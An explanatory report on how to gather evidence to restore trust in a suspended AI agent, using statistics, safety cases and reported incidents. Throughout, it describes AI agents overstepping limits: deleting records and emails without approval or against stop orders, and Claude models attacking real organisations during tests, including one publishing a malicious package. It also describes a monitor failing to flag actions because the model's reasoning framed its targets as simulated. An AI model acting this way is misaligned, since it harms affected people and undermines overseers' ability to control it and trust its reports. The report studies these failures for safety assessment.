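# Choosing what evidence to gather to re-establish trust in an AI agent's safety

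## Trust, safety claims and the cost of evidence

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal by taking actions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* repeats that report's definition of agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to do real-world tasks. The tools may be an email account, a customer database or a payment system, so an agent's mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. Anyone who deploys an agent needs some reason to believe it will do little harm. Tests provide much of that reason, but they take time and money, and some can themselves cause harm. Surgeons, drug regulators and car makers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and much of the useful theory comes from them.

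The evidence should test a safety claim, which is a statement, held with a stated confidence, that an agent causes harm no more often than a stated limit in stated conditions. For example, "we are 95% confident that when this version of the agent handles deletion requests in our customer database, it deletes without approval in at most 1 request in 1,000." Without the conditions, nobody can tell which tests are relevant. Without the limit, no result could count against the claim, and without the confidence, ten clean tests would look as good as ten thousand. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, gives a similar template for autonomous vehicles (AVs), with blanks for the accident rate, the accident-free miles observed and the confidence they justify.

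### How a claim comes undone

An incident is the most obvious way to lose a safety claim. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. One such event proves that the failure rate is not zero, and usually that earlier tests missed at least one way the agent could fail. Incidents can happen without an attacker, since *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that exceed their permissions because the extra access looks useful. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, classified 276 reports (4.2% of the total) as involving consequential or hard-to-reverse actions that an agent took without asking.

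Old tests also become weaker evidence of an agent's present behaviour when the agent changes. The change may be a new model, a new instruction or a new harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 286 tasks on each of 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. A claim about one combination is therefore weak evidence about another. Repairs are changes too, and in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that if a test vehicle caused a death, the redesign that followed could make the fatality data obsolete. Strigini finds it absurd to treat an upgraded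 vehicle as having no experience, and then asks the harder question of how much the old experience proves.

Evidence about an agent may also stop applying when its work changes, even if the agent stays the same. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison republished, Yue explained that this had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step that condenses a long working history to fit the model's limits, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent kept deleting emails despite repeated orders to stop. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue attributed the mistake to overconfidence after weeks of success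 on the toy inbox. That success was evidence only of how the agent handled small inboxes.

### A suspended office agent

An invented case combines several of these problems. A company uses an office agent to look up customer information, edit records, make payments and delete unneeded records. The agent is supposed to get approval before it deletes anything, but it deletes customer records without approval, and the company suspends it. The developer says it has fixed the fault. The company has to decide whether to use the agent again, and it can pay for only a limited number of tests.

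It helps to divide the agent's work into regions, which are sets of tasks or conditions that testers treat as alike, such as all irreversible deletions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly sorts an agent's actions by consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. In its scripted day of 18 actions, spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that the user's goals required and some that went too far. A region is therefore a place to look for failures, though most actions in it may be proper.

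Each region has an exposure, the share of the agent's real work that falls in it, and a severity, the harm done by one failure there. If a botched lookup counts as 1 unit of harm, the company might arrive at these figures:

| Region | Exposure | Severity | Expected failure rate | Expected harm per task | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 70% | 1 | 2% | 0.0140 | 13% |
| Reversible edits | 25% | 10 | 1% | 0.0250 | 22% |
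| Payments | 4.5% | 100 | 0.5% | 0.0225 | 20% |
| Irreversible deletions | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.0500 | 45% |
| All work | 100% | | | 0.1115 | 100% |

The expected harm in a region is its exposure times its failure rate times its severity. Deletions make up only one task in 200 but account for about 45% of the expected harm per task (0.05 of 0.1115 units). A count of failures would hide this almost completely. In a random sample of 1,000 of the agent's ordinary tasks, the company should expect about 17 failures, 14 of them in lookups. It should expect only five deletions per sample, and one failed deletion in every 20 samples.

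The 45% depends on a failure rate that nobody has measured since the repair. If the true rate for deletions is 0.1%, their share of the harm drops to about 8%, and if it is 5%, their share rises to 80%. The company can get exposures from its logs and severities from an argument about costs, but it can only guess the failure rate after a repair until someone tests it.

### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule describes how a test result should move such a guess. The prior is the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. What connects them is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

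posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that the repair either worked completely, so that the agent never again deletes without approval, or missed the cause, so that it still does so in 5% of deletion tasks. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that the repair worked, which is odds of 4 to 1. (This agrees with the table, since a 20% chance of a 5% failure rate gives an expected rate of 1%.) Testers then run 40 independent deletion tasks and see no failures. This result is certain if the repair worked and has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.13, or about 7.8, so the posterior odds are about 31 to 1 and the probability that the repair worked rises from 80% to 97%.

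The 40 tests provide a lot of reassurance, partly because the calculation considers only a full repair and a useless one. The repair may instead have worked in part, leaving a failure rate of 0.5%. A clean run of 40 would then be 82% probable, so the likelihood ratio between a full repair and a partial one is only about 1.2. The tests nearly rule out a useless repair but provide little evidence that the repair was full rather than partial.

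### What a clean record proves

If testers would rather not list the possibilities in advance, they can use a rule of thumb that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published for medicine in 1983. The rule of three holds that if *n* independent tests show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the derivation. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

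(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the approximation for *n* above 30, but it is close even at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with the record ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

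For the office agent, 300 deletions without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000. Collecting them from ordinary work would be slow, because only 0.5% of the agent's tasks involve a deletion, so even 300 would take about 60,000 tasks.

Independence between tests matters a great deal because, as Strigini notes, failures from software faults and imperfect machine learning tend to occur with high probability in specific situations. If the agent goes wrong only when an approval message arrives late, 300 near-copies of a request that is approved on time amount to little more than one test. The tests must also detect failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial with no adverse events to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Similarly, if the agent deletes something and the test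 software does not log it, the result will look clean.

The phrase "95% confidence" is easy to misread because it has two meanings, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes. In classical statistics, which includes the rule of three, it means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time. In Bayesian statistics, it means that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, given the prior and the data. The company wants to know the Bayesian probability, which can't be calculated without a prior.

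The choice of prior can greatly change the estimated risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old contrast agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that figure and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, the upper bound after the same 167 patients is 0.11%, about sixteen times lower. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid and use everything they know. Zhao and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, warn that a complete prior usually contains assumptions nobody can justify, and that these can decide the answer when the data contain few or no failures. Their concern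 seems more important for an AI agent returning after an incident, because the company has mainly the developer's word that the repair worked, whereas the radiologists had long experience of a similar product.

### The price of a strict limit

The amount of testing needed rises quickly as the limit gets stricter. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the best-known demonstration, using autonomous vehicles. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. (The rule of three gives the same answer, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. More frequent harms take far fewer miles to bound. For reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100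 million miles, the paper's figure is 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

These figures assume a perfect record and a car that nobody alters for the whole period, but developers do alter their cars, and their agents too. An office agent is far easier to test than a car, and many companies could run 3,000 trial deletions. However, a limit of one in a million would take three million clean tests, all on a version that the developer might replace within weeks. Plain testing alone cannot support a claim with a limit that low.

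### Finding failures, estimating a rate, showing a limit

"Testing the agent" can mean three different jobs, and a set of tests that suits one may be nearly useless for another.

Testers looking for failures go where they suspect trouble, vary the conditions of the original incident, and succeed when something breaks. Their tasks need not resemble the agent's ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from 44 documented cases in which agents had overstepped. This is a sensible way to provoke the problem, but it means their 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

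To estimate a failure rate, testers need tasks that represent the real work, or at least a known way to correct for the difference. They also need to see failures, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many they observe. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 failures. If 1% of the office agent's deletions go wrong, testers would need roughly 9,600 test deletions to see that many. Estimating the rate of road deaths with the same precision would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

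Showing that a failure rate is below a limit takes less evidence than measuring the rate precisely. If the company's limit is 1%, it does not have to know whether the rate is 0.2% or 0.02%, and 300 deletions without a failure are enough. But a good agent can fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 deletions without a failure, and one with a rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. A plan that allows one failure needs about 473 tests to support the same limit, but the agent with the 0.1% rate passes it 92% of the time. The number of tests needed also rises steeply as the agent's true rate approaches the limit. Kalra and Paddock find that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it is safer.

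The company will probably want to search for failures first, since finding one unauthorised deletion on the first afternoon would settle the developer's claim without further testing. If fifty attempts to reproduce the original incident produce no unauthorised deletions, they still should not count toward the 300, because they resemble that incident rather than ordinary deletion requests and barely test the other ways the agent could fail.

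## Stating the claim and finding out what failed

Much of the office agent's old safety claim may still hold after the incident, so the company should work out which part failed before choosing any tests. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a document called a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the usual definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers start the document when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system.

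### Breaking the claim into parts

A safety case is shaped like a tree, with the safety claim at the top, the sub-claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for deductive steps wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This often requires a side claim that the sub-claims cover every way to fail, and the side claim needs evidence too.

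AI developers have begun to write such arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) into eight numbered claims. The claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely has four sub-claims, including one based on experience with earlier models and another based on an assessment of the current ones. A separate claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient. This works as a side claim, because the other claims provide little assurance if Anthropic has overlooked a serious threat.

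The office agent needs a much smaller tree. Take the claim that it deletes without approval in at most 1 deletion request in 1,000. Before the incident, the company's case might have rested on four sub-claims and a side claim:

| Part of the claim | Evidence before the incident | Standing now |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the agent can tell when an action will delete a record | It labelled 500 sample actions correctly | Stands: the agent called its action a deletion |
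| Memory: the approval rule is still in the agent's working history when it acts | The rule was present at the end of 200 short sessions | In doubt: the incident came late in a long session |
| Waiting: with the rule in view, the agent asks for approval and waits | 3,000 trial deletions in short sessions, all with approval | In doubt: the incident may be a counterexample |
| Logging: the logs record every deletion | Logs matched the database | Stands: they still match |
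| Completeness (side claim): there is no other route to an unapproved deletion | The developer reviewed the software | In doubt: the repair changed the software |

A reason to doubt part of a safety case is usually called a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, as the unauthorised deletion may be for the claim that the agent waits for authorisation. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as missing log entries. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt what is inferred from the evidence, even if the evidence itself is accurate. For example, the short sessions went well, but they are weak evidence about long ones.

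Barrett and colleagues treat a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it. This rule suits the office agent's case, because one unauthorised deletion leaves the company without a sound argument that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, even though it does not prove that the rate is higher.

A table like this goes out of date unless someone records why each entry changed. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) presents a form for doing so, based on 46 papers. The form records what triggered the doubt, in which version, who raised it, which component and conditions it applies to, how the developer plans to address it, what risk will remain, and whether the matter is closed. The card for memory would list the incident as the trigger, long sessions as the conditions and the developer's repair as the remedy. Its status would be open, because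 nobody has tested the repair. Gohar and colleagues warn that without a stated scope, people may ignore a failure or over-generalise it. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet done user studies.

Some doubts are easy to miss because nobody wrote down the assumption they concern. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions behind tests for dangerous abilities in a model: that testers have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that testers have drawn out everything the model can do. They want developers to state and justify each one. The company testing the office agent also relied on a stand-in, using short sessions to represent all sessions, and memory and waiting both depend on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*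 (2026) lists a similar problem among the defeaters of its example case, where two claims rest on the same proxy test, so one flaw in that test can remove the support for both.

### Evidence that can tell a claim from its denial

Suppose the company asks the repaired agent whether it needs approval to delete a record, and the agent answers yes. This is consistent with the claim that the agent waits for approval, but the agent would very probably have given the same answer on the morning of the incident, so the company has learned very little.

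Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by comparing the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false (¬*c*). One measure they recommend comes from Kemeny and Oppenheim:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1. It is positive for evidence that favours the claim, near zero for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. If the agent answers yes with a probability of 98% whether or not the repair worked, a yes scores 0/1.96, or zero. The 40 clean trial deletions in the earlier calculation, with probabilities of 100% and 13%, score 0.87/1.13, or 0.77. The measure is the likelihood ratio on another scale, since a ratio of *L* gives (*L* − 1)/(*L* + 1).

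The score also depends on how the company states the counterclaim. If the counterclaim is the partial repair considered earlier, the same 40 deletions score only 0.10. "The repair did not work" is therefore too vague to choose tests by. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby do not advise putting numbers on these probabilities. They think rough grades such as low, medium and high already bring significant benefits. This makes sense, because the main task is to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false.

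### Finding the weakest part

Sensitivity analysis shows which sub-claim most affects confidence in the top claim. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, give an example in which two separate lines of evidence support one claim, as tests and a formal proof might both support the claim that a system is fit for use. They assume confidence of 0.8 in the first line and 0.7 in the second, weight how strongly each supports the claim at 0.9 and 0.7, and calculate an overall confidence of 0.857. They then vary one value at a time from 0 to 1, holding the rest fixed. Varying confidence in the first line moves overall confidence between 0.49 and 0.949. By the same formula, varying confidence in the second moves it only between 0.72 and 0.916. A tornado graph shows these ranges as bars, with the longest at the top.

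A weakness in any one part does more damage to the office agent's case, because the top claim depends on every part holding. One method Barrett and colleagues use for such arguments is to multiply the confidences in the parts. Suppose the company is 99% confident of recognition and of logging, 97% of completeness, 94% of waiting and 90% of memory. Its confidence in the top claim is then about 80%. Certainty about memory would raise that to 89%, certainty about waiting to 86%, and certainty about any other part to 83% at most. Testing the agent's memory in long sessions could therefore raise confidence the most.

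Small doubts add up quickly under this method. Barrett and colleagues found that a seven-component fragment of a safety case needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. Multiplying the confidence levels also treats the doubts as independent, which is questionable for memory and waiting because both depend on the same short sessions.

Guiochet and colleagues point out that the tornado graph cannot show the effect of changing several values together and does not show which value would be easiest to raise. Barrett and colleagues account for effort with a priority score. For each doubt, they add the probability that it is justified to the gain in overall confidence from refuting it, then divide the sum by the effort of settling it. In their illustration, one doubt scores 1.38 and another 0.85. However, the probabilities (0.75 and 0.65) are much larger than the gains (0.08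 and 0.03), so the score hardly depends on how much each doubt matters. Barrett and colleagues advise users to check how much the choice of weights affects the result.

The judgements behind these numbers take time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) models the work that three methods require. For an argument with about 350 elements, close to the average of six published cases, the model predicts 13 hours for Certus (Diemert and Weber's own method, which uses verbal grades of belief), 14 hours for Bayesian networks and 26 hours for Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates uncertainty from disbelief. These predictions are for the average case, in which software supplies sensible defaults for most steps. If users had to make every decision themselves, they would make 971 decisions with Bayesian networks, 1,716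 with Dempster-Shafer theory and more than 10,000 with Certus. The predicted hours assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each of the others. Diemert and Weber chose these times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations.

A tree as small as the office agent's would take about an hour, which is little work compared with 3,000 trial deletions. It is less clear whether the numbers are reliable. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. They also report that Bloomfield and Rushby consider the calculated confidences useful mainly for comparisons. Ranking the sub-claims is a comparison, and it requires much less accuracy than deciding whether the agent is safe.

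### Anthropic's change of explanation

Sensitivity analysis can show where the company's doubts are greatest, but not what caused the incident. Anthropic had to answer that question in 2026. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests asked the models to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* quotes the original explanation, which was that there had been a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests, and that when Claude came across real systems, "it treated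 them as part of the exercise."

If this was an honest mistake, closing the connection would largely fix it. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had also identified two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, gave the detailed analysis on 9 September, after a further check of old transcripts had turned up a fourth incident. It calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

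The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. It would write this if it sincerely believed it, but also if it was explaining away evidence to the contrary to carry on with its task, so the statements score close to zero on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure as evidence for either explanation.

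In a separate and more informative incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration cannot fully explain how Mythos 5 behaves.

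### Replaying the transcript with different evidence

To tell the explanations apart, Anthropic cut off the transcript of the incident at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. Better evidence that the internet was real should have made Mythos 5 stop if it had made an honest mistake, but not if it was reckless.

Anthropic also checked whether the model could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident (what a computer system returned after an action) without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question of whether the system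 was real in the other 27%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and the original model was not. But even if the model had judged all of that 27% to be real, most of the gap would remain.

The researchers then added details, such as security certificates, to strengthen the evidence that the model was either on the real internet or in a simulation. They did this at two points in the transcript, once while the model was still exploring and once when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At the later point, the realism cues raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays whichever cues it saw. At the earlier point it went ahead in roughly 74% to 89%, again with no clear effect from the cues. The cues changed what the model wrote about its target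 without clearly changing whether it went ahead, which is very hard to reconcile with an honest mistake.

A blunter edit did change its behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A model indifferent to real harm would not have stopped like this. The results fit recklessness in the ordinary sense, because Mythos 5 carried on when it had reason to think the harm might be real and mostly stopped only when there was no doubt.

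The original instructions had not specified which systems were in scope, so Anthropic also tried a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a few turns of continued activity can override an instruction.

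Anthropic acknowledges that replays have limits. Edited transcripts and simulated responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. Because each replay starts partway through, the model may simply be continuing the harmful behaviour already in the transcript. Other language models graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every grade. They therefore trust differences between conditions more than any single percentage. This is somewhat reassuring, because the argument here depends on those differences.

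Their other methods gave weaker evidence:

- They read the model's written reasoning, but models do not write down everything that affects their actions.
- They interrupted the transcript to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It admitted this in 27% of answers when they described the question as private and in 13% otherwise. The answers also varied with the wording of the question.
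- They used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool found signs that it registered them as real. These tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, which was in dispute with Mythos 5. The replays seem to be better evidence for deciding whether the model made an honest mistake or was reckless.

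### Different models, different faults

The same misconfiguration exposed a different weakness in each model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack it. Further proof that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's systems from 69% to 67%. A notice from the company saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

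An unreleased research model had seemed more careful because, during the incident, it recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been partly luck. However, when the instructions allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always quit soon after its intended target went offline.

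A test that gave Opus 4.7 more evidence of realism would therefore have missed its main fault, which concerned permission. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. In safety-case terms, the completeness side claim had failed. Anthropic has since added such exercises and tested newer models on them.

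### Replaying the deletion

The office company can run the same kind of experiment on a copy of its database, using the suspended version of the agent. Suppose the developer says that compaction removed the approval rule from the agent's working history, as happened to Yue's agent, and that the repair keeps the rule in place. That would be a failure of memory. The agent may instead have still had the rule but failed to wait for approval, deleting the records to finish its task. The company can put the rule back into the transcript and see whether the agent now waits.

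How strongly a replay supports forgetting over recklessness depends on where the rule is placed. Assume that an agent that had only forgotten the rule would always wait once reminded, and that a reckless agent would respond to reminders as Mythos 5 did. If the rule comes immediately before the deletion, even the reckless agent waits 90% of the time, so a replay in which the agent waits scores only 0.10/1.90, or 0.05, on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure. If the rule comes three turns earlier, the reckless agent waits 40% of the time, and the same result scores 0.60/1.40, or 0.43.

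The company should also replay several different long sessions, because repeated runs from one point in one transcript are far from independent. If the agent deletes records even when it can see the rule, the developer has repaired the wrong fault or only one of the faults, and the company will need new evidence that the agent waits when it should, as well as evidence that it remembers the rule.

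## What earlier tests and records still prove

The office company has months of records of its agent at work and should search them before running new tests. The recorded actions have already happened, so searching can't cause another deletion, and it may turn up failures nobody noticed. A lack of complaints is a poor substitute for searching. When Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had broken into during security tests, the two it reached had not detected anything.

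### Searching Anthropic's transcripts

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs.

The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned the missed transcripts and found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

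Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from model training and many tests unrelated to security. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

### What an empty search proves

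How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on the detection rate *d*, the probability that the search would find an incident if there were one. Ignoring false alarms, the search finds nothing with probability 1 if there is no incident and 1 − *d* if there is one. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no incident" is therefore 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 for a detection rate of 90%, 2 for 50%, and about 1.01 for 1%.

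Usually nobody knows a search's detection rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 95% or 5%. The search then has a 50% chance of missing a single incident, just as it would if the rate were known to be 50%. If there are ten incidents, a search that catches each one independently half the time would miss all ten about once in 1,000 searches. The search with the unknown rate would miss all ten about 30% of the time, because if it misses one incident, its rate is probably 5% and it will probably miss the others too. A search with an unknown detection rate that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence even against a large number of incidents.

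Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence about its detection rate. If those four were a random sample of incidents, we could be 95% confident that the search detects more than 47% of them (0.47⁴ is about 5%). But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, and they all happened in tests built by the same partner. The search is therefore fairly good evidence that there are no more incidents like those four, and weaker evidence about other kinds.

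Detection rates can also differ greatly between failures. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, on three of the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. But it caught the unreleased research model's attack only because that model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was doing. It seems sensible to search transcripts twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without.

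The office company has an easier job, since an unapproved deletion appears in the logs as a deletion with no matching approval before it. The company can also measure its detection rate by planting invented cases in a copy of the logs. If it plants 60 varied examples and the search finds them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate, at least for failures that resemble the planted ones.

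### What the log needs to record

A log may record every failure without recording what kind each one was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a car's next move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should, but some logs record only that it failed.

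Whether an analysis accounts for the type of mistake makes no difference to the number of tests needed until the first failure, but then it can make a very large difference. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who accounts for the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An analysis that ignores the type gives a figure about a thousand times smaller, even though it uses a cautious method.

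Under weaker assumptions, no number of correct decisions is enough if the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one of the two mistakes. Seeing that mistake even once is then overwhelming evidence that the monitor isn't good.

The office agent's log should therefore record whether the agent never asked for approval, asked but did not wait, or used an approval meant for another record. These failures cast doubt on different parts of the safety case, and labelling them all "unauthorised deletion" would hide the differences. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between significant updates or changes in operating conditions, and the company's agent has just had a significant update.

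### Carrying results across a change

Assessors tend to treat evidence from before a change as all or nothing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, counts past operation only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this wastes useful evidence, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. Counting every old test in full is no better, since it assumes the change did no harm.

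Conservative Bayesian inference offers something in between. The assessor makes a few statements that the evidence can justify, and the method reports the lowest confidence compatible with them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The calculation has five steps:

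1. State the claim. Here it is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios.
2. State a belief about each season separately. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in winter, and equally confident for summer.
3. State how likely it is that the new setting is no worse than the old one. The assessor says 90%, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.
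4. Count the scenarios completed without failure in each season.
5. Take every prior that fits the statements in steps 2 and 3, update each one on the clean scenarios, and report the lowest posterior probability that the claim is true.

They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 clean summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. The benefit of adding more winter scenarios then levels off.

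The formula that Salako and colleagues proved for these constraints explains why it levels off. Write θ for the confidence in step 2 and φ for the "no worse" belief in step 3, with φ greater than θ. Let *g* be the target rate (1 in 10,000), *p* the limit (1 in 1,000), *a* the number of old clean tests and *b* the number of new ones. If the lowest possible failure rate is zero and there is at least one old test, the worst-case confidence is G/(G + H + J), where:

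- G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − *g*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ, for the case where both settings meet the target
- H = (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ᵇ, for the case where the old setting was perfectly safe but the new one just misses the limit
- J = (φ − θ)(1 − *p*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ, for the case where both settings just miss the limit

Tests in the old setting shrink J, because a system that misses the limit in both settings would eventually have failed in the old one. They don't affect H, because a system that performs perfectly in the old setting would have a clean record there however badly it performs in the new one. Once J is small, more tests in the old setting can't help.

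With the driving example's inputs, this formula gives confidences of about 83% and 85%, somewhat lower than Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report, and makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones. The exact exchange rate is therefore less certain than the fact that the discount is large. The benefit peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios, which replace about 260 summer ones. It then declines because a very long clean record makes it increasingly likely that the system was perfect in the old setting, and in the worst case, that is when it is inadequate in the new one.

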